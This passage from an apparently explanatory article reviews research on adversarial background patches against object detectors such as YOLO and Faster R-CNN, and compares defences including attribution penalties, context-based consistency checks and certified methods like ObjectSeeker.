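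The white square result is also a reason to interpret the attack cautiously. Covering that corner did not reduce the detector's performance, so the detector hardly needs what is normally there, but a computed pattern in the same place lowered performance by 20 points. A simplified calculation shows how both can be true. The patch consists of 30,000 numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Suppose each of them can raise or lower an object's score by 0.0001 in log-odds. If the patch is random noise, the effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.0001 × √30,000, or 0.02. If an attacker sets every number in the harmful direction, the total is 0.0001 × 30,000, or 3, which is enough to lower a score from 0.82 to 0.18.

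Real networks don't just add up the effects of pixels, but the attacker has the same advantage. The experiment therefore shows that background far from an object can influence the detector's decision. The detector may depend much less on ordinary backgrounds, and masking is a better way to measure that dependence.

### Other attacks from the background

Two papers from 2018 used the background this way before Saha's group did. *DPatch* described a small patch that made detectors ignore the other objects in an image. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues changed only a few areas of background, too faintly for people to notice. This lowered the performance of all 13 detectors they tested, while random noise of the same strength barely affected it.

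The effect faded with distance from the object and was strongest for small objects, as receptive fields would lead us to expect. The type of network mattered too. In the group with the smallest objects, Faster R-CNN lost 77% of its mAP both with VGG-16 and with the much deeper ResNet-152. In the group with the largest objects, it lost 5% with VGG-16 and 40% with ResNet-152, which has a far wider receptive field. (The attack also tried to create false detections, so some of these losses may not be missed objects.)

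Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, printed a patch and held it in view of a webcam. The patch suppressed most of YOLOv3's detections elsewhere in the scene, but worked less well on objects farther from it.

Transformer detectors may be more vulnerable to background patches because self-attention connects every position in the image to every other. In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), a patch near the corner of the image reduced DETR's mAP to as little as 2.07, even though the researchers ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch. But *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that some attacks of this type work only on attention that covers the whole image, not on deformable attention, the sparse kind in many current detectors. The DETR result is therefore a poor guide to how well the same attack would work on a newer transformer detector.

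### Reducing the influence of the background

Saha and colleagues also tried to make YOLOv2 less vulnerable. The table gives mAP on clean images and on images with one patch per kind of object:

| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean | With patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Trained on patched images, 30 steps per patch | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |
| Trained on patched images, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.46 |
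| Late layers with 1 by 1 filters | 59.55 | 59.57 | None |
| Trained with pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Penalty on outside influence, measured at the pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.83 |
| Penalty on outside influence, measured at a middle layer | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |

Training on attacked images, a common defence against adversarial perturbations, only lowered accuracy here. The detector may have seen too few patches, because they are slow to compute. The version with 2,000 steps took almost six days.

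The version with 1 by 1 filters in its late layers has a narrower receptive field. The patch did not change its mAP, which is good evidence that the patch's influence normally reaches the object through those layers. Without the patch, this version's mAP is 17 points below the ordinary detector's, and with the patch it is only 3 points above.

The researchers made the pasted-object images by cutting an object out of one training photograph, placing it at the same position in another, and blurring its edges. The new surroundings give few clues to what the object is, so training on these images encourages the detector to learn more from the object itself.

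The best result came from adding a penalty to the training loss. For each box, let *y* be the detector's confidence in the object's class, and let *A* be the feature map at the network's sixteenth layer, which has several channels *k* at each position (*i*, *j*). The penalty takes three steps:

influence(i, j) = sum over all k of |∂y ÷ ∂A(i, j, k)|

share(i, j) = influence(i, j) ÷ total influence over the whole map

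penalty = −(sum of the shares inside the box)

The derivative in the first line is the rate at which the confidence changes when one feature changes slightly. Taking its absolute value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. The second line turns the influences into shares that add up to 1. The penalty is therefore −1 if all the influence comes from inside the box and 0 if none does, and training is designed to minimize it. If the influence totals 6 inside the box and 4 outside, the penalty is −0.6. Reducing the outside influence to 1.5 lowers the penalty to −0.8.

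This lowered performance on clean images by less than one point and nearly halved the loss from the patch. The patch still caused a loss of 11 points, for two likely reasons. The features inside the box already contain some information from outside it, and the derivative describes only the effect of slight changes, whereas a patch changes the image a lot.

The second point also affects how far to trust the test. The attack follows the network's gradients to find a harmful pattern, so a penalty on gradients could make such patterns harder to find without removing them. The researchers computed new patches for the retrained detector, which is much better than reusing the old ones. Testing it with patches computed on other detectors as well would help show whether the improvement is real.

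### Why some remedies cost accuracy

The clean test photographs show objects in their usual surroundings, so context helps a detector find them. A detector that stops using context should miss some borderline objects, unless it learns to use more information from the object itself. This is one reason accuracy falls on clean photographs, but the results for individual classes suggest that it isn't the only one.

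With 1 by 1 filters, the clean score fell by 34 points for sofas and 33 for trains, but by only about 6 for bottles and cars. The receptive field had probably become too narrow to cover a whole sofa. If missing context were the main problem, the score should have fallen most for small objects such as bottles.

Training with pasted objects shows the opposite pattern. Scores fell by 20 points for chairs, 18 for potted plants and 15 for bottles, but hardly changed for aeroplanes and dining tables. Chairs, plants and bottles are often small or partly hidden, and a detector needs the surrounding scene to help find such objects.

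The penalty adapts to the size of each box, so every part of a large object such as a sofa can still influence its score. The average loss was small, but potted plants lost 5 points and bottles 3, while buses and cats improved. The result for small objects matters more than the average to someone who needs to find distant stop signs.

Across these three remedies, the less the patch affected the detector, the more accuracy it lost on clean images.

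### Adding altered images instead

Two experiments from 2026 reduced detectors' dependence on context without making them perform worse on ordinary images. *ContextShift* retrained YOLO26 on COCO's usual 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. Each version of the detector was trained on one kind of alteration, such as new backgrounds or objects of a different size.

In the main comparison of five versions, AP on 990 unaltered photographs rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.903, a gain of 1.1 to 2.6 points, and the number of misses fell by 8.9% to 21.1%. Both results describe the same improvement, because the published AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version. The percentages are larger because they express the gain as a share of the original misses per image, which was 0.123.

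It isn't clear that the detector improved because it relied less on context. Enlarging objects also helped, although it leaves most of the background unchanged. The researchers argue that the alterations must be responsible because repeating training photographs usually doesn't help, but they did not check this by training a version with 11,000 extra unaltered images. In new scenes, the version trained on new backgrounds reached a relative AP of only 0.39, compared with 0.35 for ordinary training.

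The paper also reports that training on new backgrounds raised relative AP by 11.3 points on alterations the detector had not trained on. That figure is the retrained detector's average over four alterations minus the ordinary detector's average over five, including new scenes, by far the hardest. Over the same four alterations, the retrained detector averages 0.880 and the ordinary one 0.872, a gain of less than one point.

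Meivar and Avidan worked with image-retrieval networks and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights amounting to less than 0.4% of the network. During training, the original network sees an object with a wide margin of background, and the adapted network sees the same object with a narrower one. The adapted network learns to produce the same description as the original. These are the results on COCO for the three networks they adapted:

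| Network | Retention before | Retention after | Change in accuracy on full photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 60% | 64% | +0.3 points |
| SigLIP2-L | 46% | 51% | +0.5 points |
| EVA-02-MIM | 28% | 44% | +6.7 points |

An adapter trained on the same photographs with standard image alterations instead of margins lowered ViT-L's score on INSTRE from 46.3 to 44.9, while the adapter trained with margins raised it to 49.9. The gain therefore comes from varying the background and not just from extra training.

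*ContextShift* added altered photographs without removing any normal ones, and the adapter was trained to match a network that was given more of the scene. The trained networks can still use context when it is present, which is probably why their accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. That ability may also leave them open to attack through a misleading background. Neither paper tests an attack, and coping with a missing background is different from resisting one designed to mislead. The adapter may even have learned to guess the usual surroundings from the object.

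### Using the scene to catch a wrong label

Context can also help to expose an attack. If a perturbation turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign in the detector's output, the sign is still at a junction, with a stop line and perhaps a crossing nearby. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check on this idea for Faster R-CNN:

1. For each region that may contain an object, the system records the region's features and how the other regions and the whole scene modify them.
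2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, learns what these records normally look like. Each class has its own.
3. When the detector labels a new region, the system passes the record to the autoencoder for that label.
4. If the autoencoder rebuilds the record badly, the system flags the region as perturbed.

The researchers tested the check on 1,000 stop signs from COCO that the detector mislabelled after they had perturbed the signs themselves. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but catches fewer attacks:

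| Clean regions flagged by mistake | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed signs caught by the full check | 54% | 74% | 93% |
| Perturbed signs caught using only the region's own features | 33% | 64% | 91% |

The explicit context helps most at the strictest setting, which is the one that matters in practice. If a camera records ten frames a second with 100 clean regions per frame, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm a second. At a rate of 10%, nearly all the success comes from the region's own features. Those features also contain some context, so the comparison can't fully separate a sign that looks strange from a sign in the wrong place.

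A check like this needs a network that uses the surroundings, while the remedies above are meant to make the detector rely on them less, so an engineer who wants both should use separate networks. The check may also flag a real sign in an unusual place, such as a stop sign held by a road worker.

*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that attackers who know about the check can usually pass it while still fooling the detector.

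### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences work much less well once the attacker accounts for them. Saha and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise images containing their patches, and it was right 98% of the time. When they computed new patches to account for that network, it recognised only 6%, and the patches still lowered the detector's mAP to 57.66. Blurring the image before detection raised mAP from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches computed to account for the blur lowered it to 53.25.

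Newer tests confirm the problem for a wider range of defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, nine of them in full, on detectors from YOLOv2 to YOLOv7 and several other designs, with patches on pictures of people. The average AP for people was 31 without a defence and about 76 with the three best defences. Attackers who knew how the defences worked could easily bypass some of them. PAD, one of the three best, held up well, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

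Most of these defences try to find and remove the patch, and none of the 11 trains the detector to rely less on context. The patches were also on the people themselves. The benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about Saha's remedies, but it is a good reason not to treat the 64.84 for the penalty as a guaranteed minimum.

Detection can be guaranteed for some objects even when an attacker has placed a patch in the image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it hides everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. Finally, it combines the boxes from all the runs. If the image contains one patch, some of the partial images leave it out completely, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds in them.

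For a given object and patch size, the researchers can check whether this works for every position the patch could take. If it does, no pattern can hide the object completely, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The guarantee covers patches on the object and in the background, but it only ensures a correctly labelled box over part of the object. The defence lowers ordinary performance by about 1% and takes longer because it needs many extra runs.

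The guarantee covers only some of the objects in a dataset. An earlier method of the same kind, DetectorGuard, could certify about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% in COCO, even against a small patch far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* certifies two to six times as many. In the 2025 comparison, it raised YOLOv3's AP for people from 32 to 69 against a single patch, while the best defences without a guarantee reached 87.

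*ObjectSeeker* depends on the detector finding an object when much of the scene is missing. A distant stop sign that the detector finds only when the whole street is visible would get no guarantee. Training a detector to rely less on context should therefore increase the number of objects *ObjectSeeker* can certify.
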